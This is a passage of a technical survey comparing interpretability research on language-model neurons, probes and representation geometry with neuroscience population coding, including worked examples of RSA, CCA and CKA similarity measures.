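*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study that Cammarata also co-wrote, includes far more measurement. The Goodfire team set out three results that would have counted against neurons: single neurons might rarely have an identifiable role, a neuron's strong activations might be too varied for a short description, or descriptions might be too vague to predict anything. They tested for all three in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token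 to a few of many small MLPs.

In the first test, setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in these experts to zero on every pass raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence therefore comes from its strongest activations, roughly the most positive 3% and the most negative 3%.

Next, they traced which earlier neurons caused each strong activation and which later neurons used it, then grouped the activations by these connections into what they call modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Two inputs that look unrelated to a person can belong to the same mode if the model handles them in the same way.

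Finally, AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the team tested in three ways:

- A judge model used a description to predict whether the neuron would activate in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A simulation based on the description stood in for the neuron's strong activations, and undid 73% of the restorable damage from removing the neuron.
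- A model used the description to write new passages, some of which activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is the least impressive of these results because the comparison was with random text. Almost any description mentioning Colorado will separate passages about Colorado from random ones, but separating them from passages about Utah would be harder. The simulation score means more because it measures what happens to the model when a description replaces the neuron, though it covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

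### What a neuron writes

Researchers had usually judged neurons by the inputs that activate them. Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, studied the neurons' outputs instead. Each neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, and they translated that vector into words using the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026. The lens estimates how a small change along a direction in the middle of the network would affect the words the model produces later, averaged over many positions in text.

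One neuron in a Llama model activates both for a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is clearly polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but its output makes the word "John" more likely in both cases. An automated description of the inputs that activate it does not mention John.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, a given output kept roughly the same meaning in most of them, which answers the second of the old objections. They agree with the third objection that a model usually keeps a fact unless a researcher changes many neurons. But most of the neurons that carry a fact represent something related to it, so a researcher can still interpret them. In a second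 paper, they tested neurons as detectors of harmful text and as a way to steer models.

The test is easier to pass than it may appear. Calling "John" one concept works because the model has to produce the same word in each context, but a researcher can't tell from that neuron alone whether the model is representing hacking or the Bible, and has to look at what else is active.

In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a language model toward four different tasks, depending only on how strongly he applied it. Two other vectors each steered toward their own task, but their sum steered toward an unrelated one. A neuron also applies one fixed vector at varying strengths, alongside the vectors of many other neurons. Hewitt optimised his vectors to behave this way, and natural ones may not. Still, the result weakens the assumption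 that a vector has a single meaning. Research on neurons and its main rival, research on directions in activation space, both depend on this assumption.

### Larger models need more neurons

The 92.2% figure came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The study allowed each model the same 2.9% rise in loss and counted how many neurons the model had to keep on each token.

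In the four families of ordinary (dense) models, larger models kept a smaller share of their neurons, which fits Goodfire's account. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it still needed far more of them.

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
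| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Goodfire's rule kept 7.8% of the Qwen model's active neurons, but that figure left out the shared expert, which processes every token and which Goodfire left untouched. When inneratom-ai counted the shared expert, the figure rose to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced it to 12% for the same loss. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sends similar tokens to the same expert, so a neuron that receives only one kind of token looks specialised. inneratom-ai has not yet checked this in the model Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends less on the token itself.

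None of this contradicts the claim that most neurons have one main job, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately. A budget set as a percentage is also stricter for larger models, whose loss is already lower, and that may explain part of the rise. But a person cannot read a full, 286,000-part explanation of one predicted word, however clear each part is. Arora's 200 neurons were enough because they had to explain only the choice between two forms of one verb.

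The choice of text also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that safety researchers want to predict behaviour in situations nobody anticipated, where descriptions that work on ordinary documents may fail. The post suggests testing the descriptions on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, and puzzles whose rules the model has to learn from the prompt. It also proposes that an explanation of a model's behaviour should, at minimum, be more informative than reading the prompt.

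Specialists had been sceptical since October. In the MIT Technology Review coverage, Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch and said it did not make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the top models work, and wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression.

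Goodfire's November measurements address part of Potts's complaint by quantifying what had been an impression, but they do much less to address Hilton's. The teams have measured how many activations a model can lose, and how well a description predicts when a neuron will activate and what removing it will do. Any understanding of the model has to be inferred from these results. Someone could have an accurate label for every neuron and still be unable to say why the model refused a request, because that depends on how the neurons combine. Cammarata concedes that how much combinations matter is an open question.

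### The same argument about brains

Neuroscientists have argued for decades about whether to explain the brain cell by cell, as Horace Barlow proposed, or through the joint activity of large populations of cells. The 2026 findings resemble Barlow's view that faster firing signals greater certainty. In Goodfire's experiments, a neuron's strongest activations mattered most to the model and were the easiest to describe. Barlow also expected only a small fraction of cells to be active at any time. Language models fit this expectation less well, since the larger dense models have a fifth or more of their neurons active on each token.

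Studies of both monkeys and language models support treating populations of neurons as the unit. Rigotti and colleagues could still decode the monkeys' task after removing every neuron's average preference for it, and Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. In both cases, a neuron's clear preference does not show that the system relies on that neuron.

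Some reasons for doubting single cells do not apply to language models. A cortical cell's firing is noisy, so a brain has to pool many cells to get a steady signal, whereas an artificial neuron always gives the same activation for the same input. The team that found the Jennifer Aniston cell could try only a hundred or so pictures on a patient, while Goodfire could search 10 billion tokens for the inputs that activated a neuron most strongly, then write inputs that activated it even more.

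Neurons in the brain and in language models also differ in their outputs. Most brain cells either excite or inhibit all the cells they connect to, and they signal only those cells. A language model's neuron can do both, and what it adds to the residual stream is available to every later layer. This is why Shone and Dunlap could read a neuron's effect directly from its weights, while electrode recordings give neuroscientists nothing comparable.

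Finally, neurons account for less of the computation in a transformer than in a brain. Nerve cells do nearly all of a brain's signalling, so an account of neural populations is still about cells. Much of a transformer's computation happens in its attention heads, which are not made of neurons. Even if every neuron had a single clear job, a researcher would still have to explain how the attention heads weight earlier words.

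## Population codes, geometry and dynamics

Neuroscientists who doubted that single cells could explain behaviour still recorded from single cells but began to combine the recordings. On the population view, many cells together can carry precise information even if each one carries only vague information. A classic demonstration used monkeys reaching for buttons.

### Adding up broadly tuned cells

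Georgopoulos (1986) and two co-workers trained rhesus monkeys to push a central button and then whichever of eight surrounding buttons lit up. They recorded 282 cells in the arm area of the motor cortex. None of the cells responded to only one or two neighbouring directions. For 224 of them, a cosine curve described the firing rate well:

d = b + k cos θ

Here d is the firing rate, θ is the angle between the movement and the cell's preferred direction, b is the baseline, and k is the height of the curve's peak above it. For one cell, b and k were both about 17, so its rate ranged from almost zero to about 35 spikes per second.

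One such cell cannot identify a movement's direction. If b is 30 and k is 20, a rate of 45 means that the movement was about 41 degrees to one side or the other of the preferred direction. Georgopoulos therefore gave each cell a vector pointing in its preferred direction, with a length equal to the change in its firing rate from baseline. If the rate fell below baseline, the vector pointed the opposite way. The population vector is the sum of these vectors.

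For example, suppose a monkey moves its hand across a flat surface at an angle of 40 degrees. Six cells have preferred directions 60 degrees apart, each with b = 30 and k = 20. The rates below come from the cosine formula, rounded to whole spikes.

| Preferred direction | Firing rate | Change from baseline | Horizontal part | Vertical part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 45 | +15 | 15.0 | 0 |
| 60° | 49 | +19 | 9.5 | 16.5 |
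| 120° | 33 | +3 | −1.5 | 2.6 |
| 180° | 15 | −15 | 15.0 | 0 |
| 240° | 11 | −19 | 9.5 | 16.5 |
| 300° | 27 | −3 | −1.5 | 2.6 |

The horizontal parts sum to 46 and the vertical parts to about 38, which gives a direction of just under 40 degrees, although no cell prefers that direction. Without the 60-degree cell, the estimate would be about 31 degrees, so losing a cell makes the estimate worse but not useless. The shift also shows that the method works best when the preferred directions are evenly spread.

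In the monkeys, the actual movement generally fell within the 95% confidence region around the population vector. In related experiments, the vector pointed towards the target before the arm moved, and kept doing so while the animal waited up to three seconds for the signal to reach. However, the experimenters did the summing themselves, and these recordings could not show whether any part of the monkey's brain does the same.

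### Decoding from many channels

Later researchers let an algorithm choose how to weight each channel. In multi-voxel pattern analysis (MVPA), the channels are voxels, small cubes of brain tissue in which functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen. The researcher trains a classifier on patterns of voxel responses to two kinds of stimulus, such as pictures of animals and of objects, then tests it on new patterns. A linear classifier is a linear readout like the one in the exclusive-or example, but its inputs are voxel responses. It labels a pattern "animal" if the weighted sum is above the threshold and "object" if it is below.

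Such a classifier can use information that no single voxel reveals. Suppose an animal picture raises one voxel's response by one unit and lowers another's by one, while changes in the person's alertness move both up or down together by as much as five. Either voxel alone is almost useless for identifying animal pictures. A classifier that gives the two voxels weights of 1 and −1 cancels the effect of alertness and separates the categories.

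A linear probe on a neural network does the same with activations. Smith and colleagues' detector of harmful prompts was one such probe. Researchers have trained other probes to recover parts of speech, verb tense, or whether a statement is true. In both fields, a successful classifier shows that a weighted sum can extract the information, but not that the rest of the system extracts it.

### Information that nothing uses

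Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018), in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, looked for decodable information in the human brain that might also guide people's decisions. They reasoned that if the brain separates animals from objects along roughly the same boundary as their classifier, then pictures farther from the boundary should be easier to categorise, and people should respond to them faster.

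Researchers scanned 15 people looking at 92 pictures, and trained a classifier on a small cluster of voxels around each point in the brain. Separate groups of 50 people categorised the same pictures online as fast as they could. The classifier could tell living from non-living things in clusters centred on 11,745 voxels. For pictures of living things, a picture's distance from the classifier's decision boundary predicted reaction time at only 6,410 voxels, most strongly towards the front of the ventral temporal cortex, a region on the underside of the brain. For non-living things, distance didn't predict reaction time at any voxel. The classifier could also tell humans from animals at 4,863 voxels, but distance didn't predict reaction time at any of them.

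These results don't prove that the brain ignores the remaining information. The reaction times and scans came from different people, and a correlation between them is only indirect evidence of what information the brain uses. People may also classify a picture as non-living because they see no sign of life in it, in which case its distance from the boundary would matter less.

With a language model, researchers can remove the information and see what happens. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe to recover a grammatical property from the model's final layer, removed the directions the probe relied on, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until no probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common answer. Then they checked how often the model still predicted the right word, which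 it originally did 94% of the time. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy afterwards | Word accuracy, random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 36 | 94% | 94% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92% | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Part of speech, fine | 90% | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Grammatical relation | 76% | 738 | 7% | 12% |

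Elazar and colleagues found that a probe could detect the start of a phrase in BERT fairly well, but removing that information did not hurt the model's word predictions. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to how much the predictions depended on the property. They point out that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, so the result applies only to the last step. BERT could also see the word it had to predict in this test, but when they hid the word, removing the phrase information still lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

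The table also shows a limit of the method. The layer has only 768 dimensions, so removing 738 of them ruins the model's performance no matter which ones they are. The result for grammatical relations is therefore weak evidence that BERT depends on them, while the result for coarse parts of speech is much stronger evidence.

Information can also end up in a network by accident. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small sentence-reading networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One version saw only sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help it decide. Probes recovered tense from this version with about 82% accuracy, almost exactly as well as from a version trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the word vectors the networks started with, since probe accuracy fell to between 60% and 64% when those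 vectors were random.

### States, manifolds and trajectories

Decoding estimates one variable from a pattern of activity. Another approach is to study the shape that all the patterns form together. The firing rates of 100 cells at one moment are a point in a 100-dimensional state space, just as a layer's activations are a point in activation space. As a monkey's movement varies, the point moves but stays on a surface or curve that neuroscientists call a neural manifold.

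The six cells in the example above form a simple one. The cosine of a difference between two angles splits into two parts, so cell *i*, with preferred direction θᵢ, fires at

dᵢ = b + (k cos θᵢ) cos θ + (k sin θᵢ) sin θ

when the movement is at angle θ. The quantities in brackets are fixed for each cell, and only cos θ and sin θ change with the movement. All six rates therefore depend on two numbers, and the points for all possible movements form a circle lying in a flat plane within the six-dimensional space. The circle is one-dimensional in the sense that one number, the angle, gives a position on it, but it takes two dimensions to contain it. Adding 200 more cells with the same kind of tuning would not change this. Cells with narrower tuning curves would bend the circle into further dimensions.

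In practice researchers do not know the shape in advance, and typically look for it with PCA. (The section on the microprocessor describes how this can mislead them.)

A manifold describes which states occur, while a dynamical account explains how one state leads to the next. In 2013 David Sussillo and Omri Barak published a method for extracting such an account from a trained recurrent network, in "Opening the black box". They wrote the network's rule as dx/dt = F(x), where x is the list of all its units' states and F gives the direction and speed of change. The method has four steps:

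1. Train the network on a task, then hold its weights and its input constant.
2. Start from many states the network visits and adjust each one to reduce q(x) = ½|F(x)|², a measure of speed. A state where q reaches zero is a fixed point, where the network would stay forever. A state where q is merely very small is a slow point.
3. Near each fixed point, replace F with its best linear approximation and calculate whether a small push in each direction dies away or grows.
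4. Use the fixed points as a map. States settle at points where every push dies away, and pass by points where a push in some direction grows.

A single unit with the rule dx/dt = −x + tanh(2x) shows how this works. Its fixed points are at 0 and at about 0.96 and −0.96. Near 0 the linear approximation has a slope of 1, so any small push grows. Near the other two the slope is about −0.83, so small pushes die away. The unit therefore settles at one of the outer points, which stores the sign of its last strong input.

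Sussillo and Barak trained a larger network to remember three such signs at once. They found eight stable fixed points, one for each combination, laid out like the corners of a cube. Between them were saddle points, which attract the state from most directions and push it away along a few. An input pulse pushes the state off one corner, and a saddle guides it to another. This explains the network's memory without an account of what any one unit does.

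Some motor physiologists have since described reaching in similar terms. In their models, the state of the motor cortex follows a brief, roughly oscillating path from which the brain can assemble patterns of muscle activity. They report that this also explains features of single-cell responses that had seemed odd.

Hu and colleagues suggest this type of description for computation that is recurrent or extends over time. It does not carry over directly to transformers. A transformer's state also changes from layer to layer, but each layer has its own weights, so there is no single rule F whose fixed points a researcher could look for.

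### Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian explanations

In 2021 the philosopher David Barack and the neuroscientist John Krakauer named the two styles of explanation. The Sherringtonian view, after the physiologist Charles Sherrington, explains behaviour by the connections between particular cells, for example by tracing the signal behind a knee jerk from the tendon to the spinal cord and back to the muscle. The Hopfieldian view, after John Hopfield, who in 1982 described a network that stores each memory as a stable state, explains behaviour by the spaces in which a population's activity moves and the transformations between them. It treats the wiring as an implementation detail. Barack and Krakauer argued that the Hopfieldian view is better suited to explaining cognition.

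Interpretability has a similar division. Work on the wiring of InceptionV1's curve detectors is Sherringtonian. Representation engineering takes the opposite approach. Andy Zou and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as a "top-down" method that starts with a concept and looks for it in the activity of a whole layer, without first identifying neurons or circuits. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) traces this method to the Hopfieldian view.

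Their basic procedure is broadly modelled on brain imaging. To find honesty, for example, they give a model many statements, with an instruction to be honest in one version and dishonest in the other. They record a layer's activations for both versions, subtract one from the other, and use PCA to find the main direction along which the differences vary. Projecting new activations onto that direction gives an honesty score. Adding the direction to the activations, or subtracting it, can make the model behave more or less honestly. This second step, usually called steering, tests whether the direction affects behaviour, which an ordinary probe does not.

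Representation engineering adopts only part of the Hopfieldian programme. Barack and Krakauer had in mind movement through a space, whereas the honesty score measures position along one fixed line. That simplification is reasonable if each concept has its own direction. Many users of linear probes and SAEs assume this, but it is wrong for some concepts.

### Days of the week in a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) define when a feature needs more than one dimension. Any two features taken together occupy two dimensions, so the definition has to exclude simple combinations. They call a feature reducible if rotating and shifting the axes splits it into parts that are statistically independent, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together, such as breeds of dog. Otherwise, it is irreducible.

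A circle is irreducible in this sense. Month α, numbered from 1 to 12, is at (cos(2πα/12), sin(2πα/12)). The two coordinates are not independent, since the second must be 0 when the first is 1. For most months, both are nonzero.

Engels and colleagues searched for such features by grouping SAE dictionary entries that point in similar directions. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, they found circles for the days of the week (ranked 9th on a score for irreducibility), the months (28th), and the years of the twentieth century (15th). They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B.

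They then asked models questions such as which month comes four months after January. Llama 3 8B answered 143 of 144 correctly, Mistral 7B answered 125, and GPT-2 only 10, although GPT-2 also has a circle of months. In the two better models, the team changed the month in the question by moving its activation to another point on the circle and setting everything else to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer.

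Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B calculates months by adding numbers, rather than by rotating around a circle of months. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It computes the sum with 28 neurons, about 0.2% of one layer, which also handle weekdays, hours and ordinary addition. These neurons track the sum using cycles of lengths such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers, rather than a cycle of 12.

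The strongest evidence comes from swapping activations between tasks. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the activations from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied in the other direction, it produced the expected sum (or that sum plus 100) in over 60% of cases. For many questions, such as twenty months after October, the model computed the correct sum (here 30) but failed to convert it to the right month.

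The two studies are compatible. The circle encodes the month the model has read, so moving a point on it changes which month the model adds to. The addition itself happens elsewhere, in a different form. As with the probes, the shape of a representation did not show how the model used it.

### Whether the space between Monday and Tuesday means anything

If the days of the week lie on a circle, a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday might also stand for something, such as Monday night. Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" lies slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this idea directly, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B.

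Stating a clock time moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. When the team gave the model sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and pushed the activation up to halfway to the next day, the predicted time changed by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size in a direction off the ring, which they had found by comparing late times with early ones, changed it by one to two hours. Llama does represent the time of day, but almost at right angles to the ring.

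They also moved the activation around the ring at a constant speed in an early layer. The model's output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days, so the ring behaved more like seven separate states. An earlier study had found smooth changes, but it had intervened close to the output. Gupta and colleagues note that weekdays have only seven values, so their result may not apply to continuous quantities such as colour.

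### Counting characters in a line

The number of characters in a line of text can take many more values than the day of the week. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in fixed-width text. The model never sees the page, so it has to count the characters so far, work out the width from earlier lines, and judge whether the next word will fit.

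A linear probe predicts the character count almost perfectly (R² = 0.985), although the model does not store the count along a single direction. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the 150 averages lie along a twisting curve, with six dimensions capturing 95% of their variation. Their sparse dictionary, a relative of the SAE, described the same curve with ten features, each active over a range of counts. The ranges overlap and get wider as the count rises. The researchers compare these features to place cells in an animal's hippocampus, each of which fires when the animal is in a particular location.

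They give two reasons why a single direction would not work. One is that spacing 150 counts along a line, far enough apart to distinguish neighbours, would require some enormous activations. A curve can separate the points while keeping them all at similar distances from the centre.

The other reason is that the model has to compare the count with the line's width. An attention head does this by taking a dot product, which for two numbers on a straight line is their product. A count of 45 in a 50-character line would give 2,250, but a count of 80 in a 100-character line would give 8,000, even though 20 characters remain instead of 5. On a curve, the head can rotate one set of points so that each count lines up with a width a few characters larger. The dot product is then largest near the end of a line, whatever its width. Several heads use different offsets, because one head alone would respond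 about equally with 5 and with 17 characters left.

To test whether the model uses the curve, the team removed the six dimensions from an early layer. Predictions got much worse when the next token was a line break and hardly changed otherwise. Replacing the average activation for one count with that for another, within those dimensions, changed whether the model broke the line. These results are much stronger evidence than the probe's accuracy, though they come from a single, very regular task.

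### How much of the one-direction view survives

These results count against the claim that every feature is a single direction, but they are consistent with a weaker version of it. The circles and the counting curve each lie in a few dimensions, so linear methods can still find them. However, a researcher interpreting the ten counting features one at a time would see ten narrow concepts instead of the single quantity the model represents. Gurnee and colleagues call this fragmentation a "complexity tax", but they also warn that describing a curve directly takes a lot of researchers' time and is easiest when they already know which quantity to look for.

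It is also unclear how common such features are. Engels and colleagues found few that they could interpret, and could not tell whether such features are rare, have more dimensions than the search covered, or were missed for some other reason.

Some knowledge may not be represented in activation space. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system can know something tacitly, through how it is disposed to act, without any part of it representing that knowledge. A chess program might always move its knights legally because many small mechanisms together produce legal moves, with no direction, circle or curve in activation space representing the rule. A probe could find that a particular move is legal, since that is a fact about the current position, but the rule itself would exist only in the weights.

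## Comparing representations with RSA, SVCCA and CKA

Engels and colleagues found a circle of months in GPT-2 and another in Mistral 7B, and the similarity is easy to see. Most of what a layer represents has no recognisable shape, so researchers usually measure how similar two layers are with a single number. The layers may come from two language models, two copies of one network, or a network and a monkey's brain. Researchers have several formulas for this number, and for some pairs of layers, one formula gives a perfect score and another gives almost zero.

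### Units without counterparts

A neuron in one artificial network often has no counterpart in another, so researchers can't always compare two networks in the obvious way, by pairing their neurons. A unit's position in its layer also means nothing, because swapping two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change what the network computes. Two copies of a network trained from different random starting weights can have the same curve detector at unit 12 in one and unit 803 in the other.

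Searching for the best match between units could undo the shuffling, but only if single units in both networks have the same function. One network's axes may be rotated relative to the other's, so that each unit in the first corresponds to a mixture of units in the second. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier attempt to allow for this by looking for groups of units in two networks that could reproduce each other through weighted sums. In the middle layers, the largest matching groups were very small.

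Matching is even harder with brains. A person and a monkey have different numbers of neurons, and each fMRI voxel pools the activity of a great many. According to *Representational geometry*, a 2013 review by Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and Rogier Kievit, matching voxels to one another generally requires a separate dataset.

### Representational similarity analysis

In 2008 Kriegeskorte, Marieke Mur and Peter Bandettini introduced a way around the matching problem, representational similarity analysis (RSA). It never compares a neuron in one system with a neuron in the other. It has three steps:

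1. Present the same stimuli to both systems and record the pattern of activity that each stimulus produces.
2. Within each system, calculate how different the patterns are for every pair of stimuli. The resulting table is the system's representational dissimilarity matrix.
3. Correlate the entries of the two matrices, counting each pair of stimuli once.

Suppose a neuroscientist has recorded two cells in a brain area and wants to compare their responses to four pictures with those of three units in a network.

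| Picture | Firing rates of the two cells | Activations of the three units |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 5, 10 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Horse | 10, 10 | 2, 3, 3 |
| Cup | 5, 22 | 5, 5, 8 |
| Chair | 10, 22 | 7, 7, 8 |

No cell corresponds to any unit, and there are two cells but three units. We can still compute the distance between the dog and the horse in each system, which is the square root of the summed squared differences in response. This distance is √(5² + 0²) = 5 for the cells and √(1² + 2² + 2²) = 3 for the units.

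| Pair | Distance in the brain area | Distance in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Dog, horse | 5 | 3 |
| Dog, cup | 12 | 9 |
| Dog, chair | 13 | 11 |
| Horse, cup | 13 | 6.2 |
| Horse, chair | 12 | 8.1 |
| Cup, chair | 5 | 2.8 |

The two columns of distances have a correlation of 0.88, mostly because both systems put the animals close together and the objects close together. Researchers who don't trust the exact distances correlate their ranks instead, which gives 0.72 for the same data. They can also replace the distance with one minus the correlation between the two patterns. An RSA score therefore depends on the choice of distance measure and correlation as well as on the two systems.

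In the study that made the method famous, Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed people and monkeys pictures of animate and inanimate objects, as the review *Representational maps in the brain* describes. They measured activity in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), an area important for recognising objects, using fMRI in the people and single-cell recordings in the monkeys. The matrices for both species separated the animate objects from the inanimate ones.

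### Canonical correlation and its variants

Interpretability researchers first took up a different method, canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a statistical technique from the 1930s. Its similarity scores don't change under any invertible linear transformation of a layer's activations. The argument for ignoring these transformations is that later layers take weighted sums of earlier activations, so their weights could undo the transformation and leave the network's behavior unchanged.

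Let X be the table of one layer's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and let Y be the same table for another layer. Researchers first subtract the average from each column. CCA then finds one set of weights for X's units and another for Y's that make the two weighted sums correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. This correlation is ρ₁. CCA next finds the two weighted sums with the highest correlation among those uncorrelated with the first ones, which gives ρ₂, and continues until the smaller layer has no weighted sums left that are uncorrelated with all the earlier ones. The score is the average of the correlations, or of their squares.

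CCA gives a direction that carries almost none of a layer's variation the same weight as one that carries nearly all of it, so noise can strongly affect the score. To address this, Maithra Raghu and colleagues introduced singular vector CCA (SVCCA) in 2017. It keeps only the principal components that together explain a fixed share of each layer's variance, often 99%, and runs CCA on those. In 2018, Ari Morcos, Raghu and Samy Bengio proposed projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which keeps every direction but averages the correlations, giving more weight to those whose directions account for more of the layer's activations.

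Ignoring all reversible remixing makes a similarity score uninformative when a layer has at least as many units as the researcher has inputs. Suppose both layers have 100 units, all varying independently, and the researcher has 50 inputs. Weighted sums of 100 units can reproduce any pattern across 50 inputs, so CCA finds perfect correlations even if the activations are random numbers. Kornblith and colleagues proved that every score that ignores reversible linear remixing gives the same result for any two layers that are wide enough.

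### Centred kernel alignment

Kornblith and colleagues proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead. For the linear version, which they found works about as well as the alternatives, the formula is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Each entry of YᵀX measures how strongly one unit in Y varies with one unit in X. The denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1. The score also measures the similarity of the two layers' tables of dot products between inputs, so CKA is closely related to RSA.

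The two approaches can give opposite answers. Take four inputs and two patterns of activity across them, p = (½, ½, −½, −½) and q = (½, −½, ½, −½). Each has length 1, and they are at right angles. In layer X, the first unit's activations are 10p and the second unit's are q. In layer Y, the first unit's are p and the second unit's are 10q. Both layers contain the same two patterns, but X represents p ten times as strongly as q, and Y does the reverse. Multiplying the tables gives

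XᵀX = [100, 0; 0, 1]
YᵀY = [1, 0; 0, 100]
YᵀX = [10, 0; 0, 10]

CKA = (10² + 10²) / (√(100² + 1²) · √(1² + 100²)) = 200 / 10,001 ≈ 0.02

CCA gives a score of 1 because it can rescale every direction and finds both patterns in both layers. PWCCA also gives 1 because it is a weighted average of the CCA correlations, which are all 1. SVCCA's score depends on its variance threshold. Pattern p explains 100/101 of X's variance, or 99.01%, so with a 99% threshold SVCCA keeps only p from X and only q from Y, and the score is 0. With a 99.5% threshold it keeps both patterns and the score is 1.

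A score of 1 is right if a researcher wants to know whether a later layer could extract the same information from X and Y. A score of 0.02 is closer if the researcher wants to know which inputs each layer treats as alike, because X mostly separates the first two inputs from the last two, while Y mostly separates the first and third from the second and fourth. Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity measure should account for the strengths of the directions. They found that networks trained from different starting weights develop similar large principal components, and that gradient descent learns fastest along directions of large variance.

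The scores differ in which changes to a layer they ignore:

| Score | Rotating the axes | Scaling all activations equally | Stretching some directions more than others |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA with distances, as above | ignores | ignores | registers |
| CCA | ignores | ignores | ignores |
| SVCCA | ignores | ignores | ignores if it still keeps the same components |
| PWCCA | registers | ignores | registers |
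| Linear CKA | ignores | ignores | registers |

All five methods are unaffected by reordering the units, which is necessary for comparing separately trained networks. RSA is also unaffected by rotation, unless the researcher measures dissimilarity as one minus the correlation between patterns. That calculation subtracts each pattern's average across the units, which rotation can change.

On the four inputs above, RSA with squared distances gives a correlation of −0.48, which seems to conflict with a CKA of 0.02. In 2024 the neuroscientist Alex Williams proved that such differences come down to a missing step. The squared distance between inputs i and j is

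dᵢⱼ² = kᵢᵢ + kⱼⱼ − 2kᵢⱼ

where kᵢⱼ is the dot product of their activation vectors. If a researcher subtracts the average of each row and each column from the matrix of squared distances, then adds back the overall average, the first two terms disappear and only the centred dot products are left, multiplied by −2. These are the quantities CKA compares. RSA on matrices centred this way, with cosine similarity in place of correlation, is therefore the same as linear CKA, and also gives 0.02 here. CCA belongs to the same family. Rescaling each layer so that every direction has equal variance and then applying CKA gives the average squared canonical correlation, provided the layers are equally wide.

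### Finding the same layer in another network

Kornblith and colleagues tested the scores on ten convolutional networks of identical design, each trained on small photographs from different random starting weights. For each layer in one network, they used the scores to find the most similar layer in another. A sensible score should rate the layer at the same depth as most similar.

| Score | Correct layer found |
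|---|---|
| CCA, average correlation | 1.4% |
| CCA, average squared correlation | 10.6% |
| SVCCA, average correlation | 9.9% |
| SVCCA, average squared correlation | 15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |

The networks had about ten layers, so random guessing would be right about a tenth of the time, and the CCA-based scores did little better. On transformers, whose layers all have the same width, every score beat chance and CKA had no clear advantage. The result is therefore stronger evidence about wide convolutional layers than about language models.

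Kornblith and colleagues also used CKA to study a convolutional network that they had made eight times deeper by repeating its layers. The deeper network was less accurate, and CKA showed that more than half of its layers had nearly the same representation as the last one. Linear probes on each layer confirmed that accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network, so the later layers added almost nothing.

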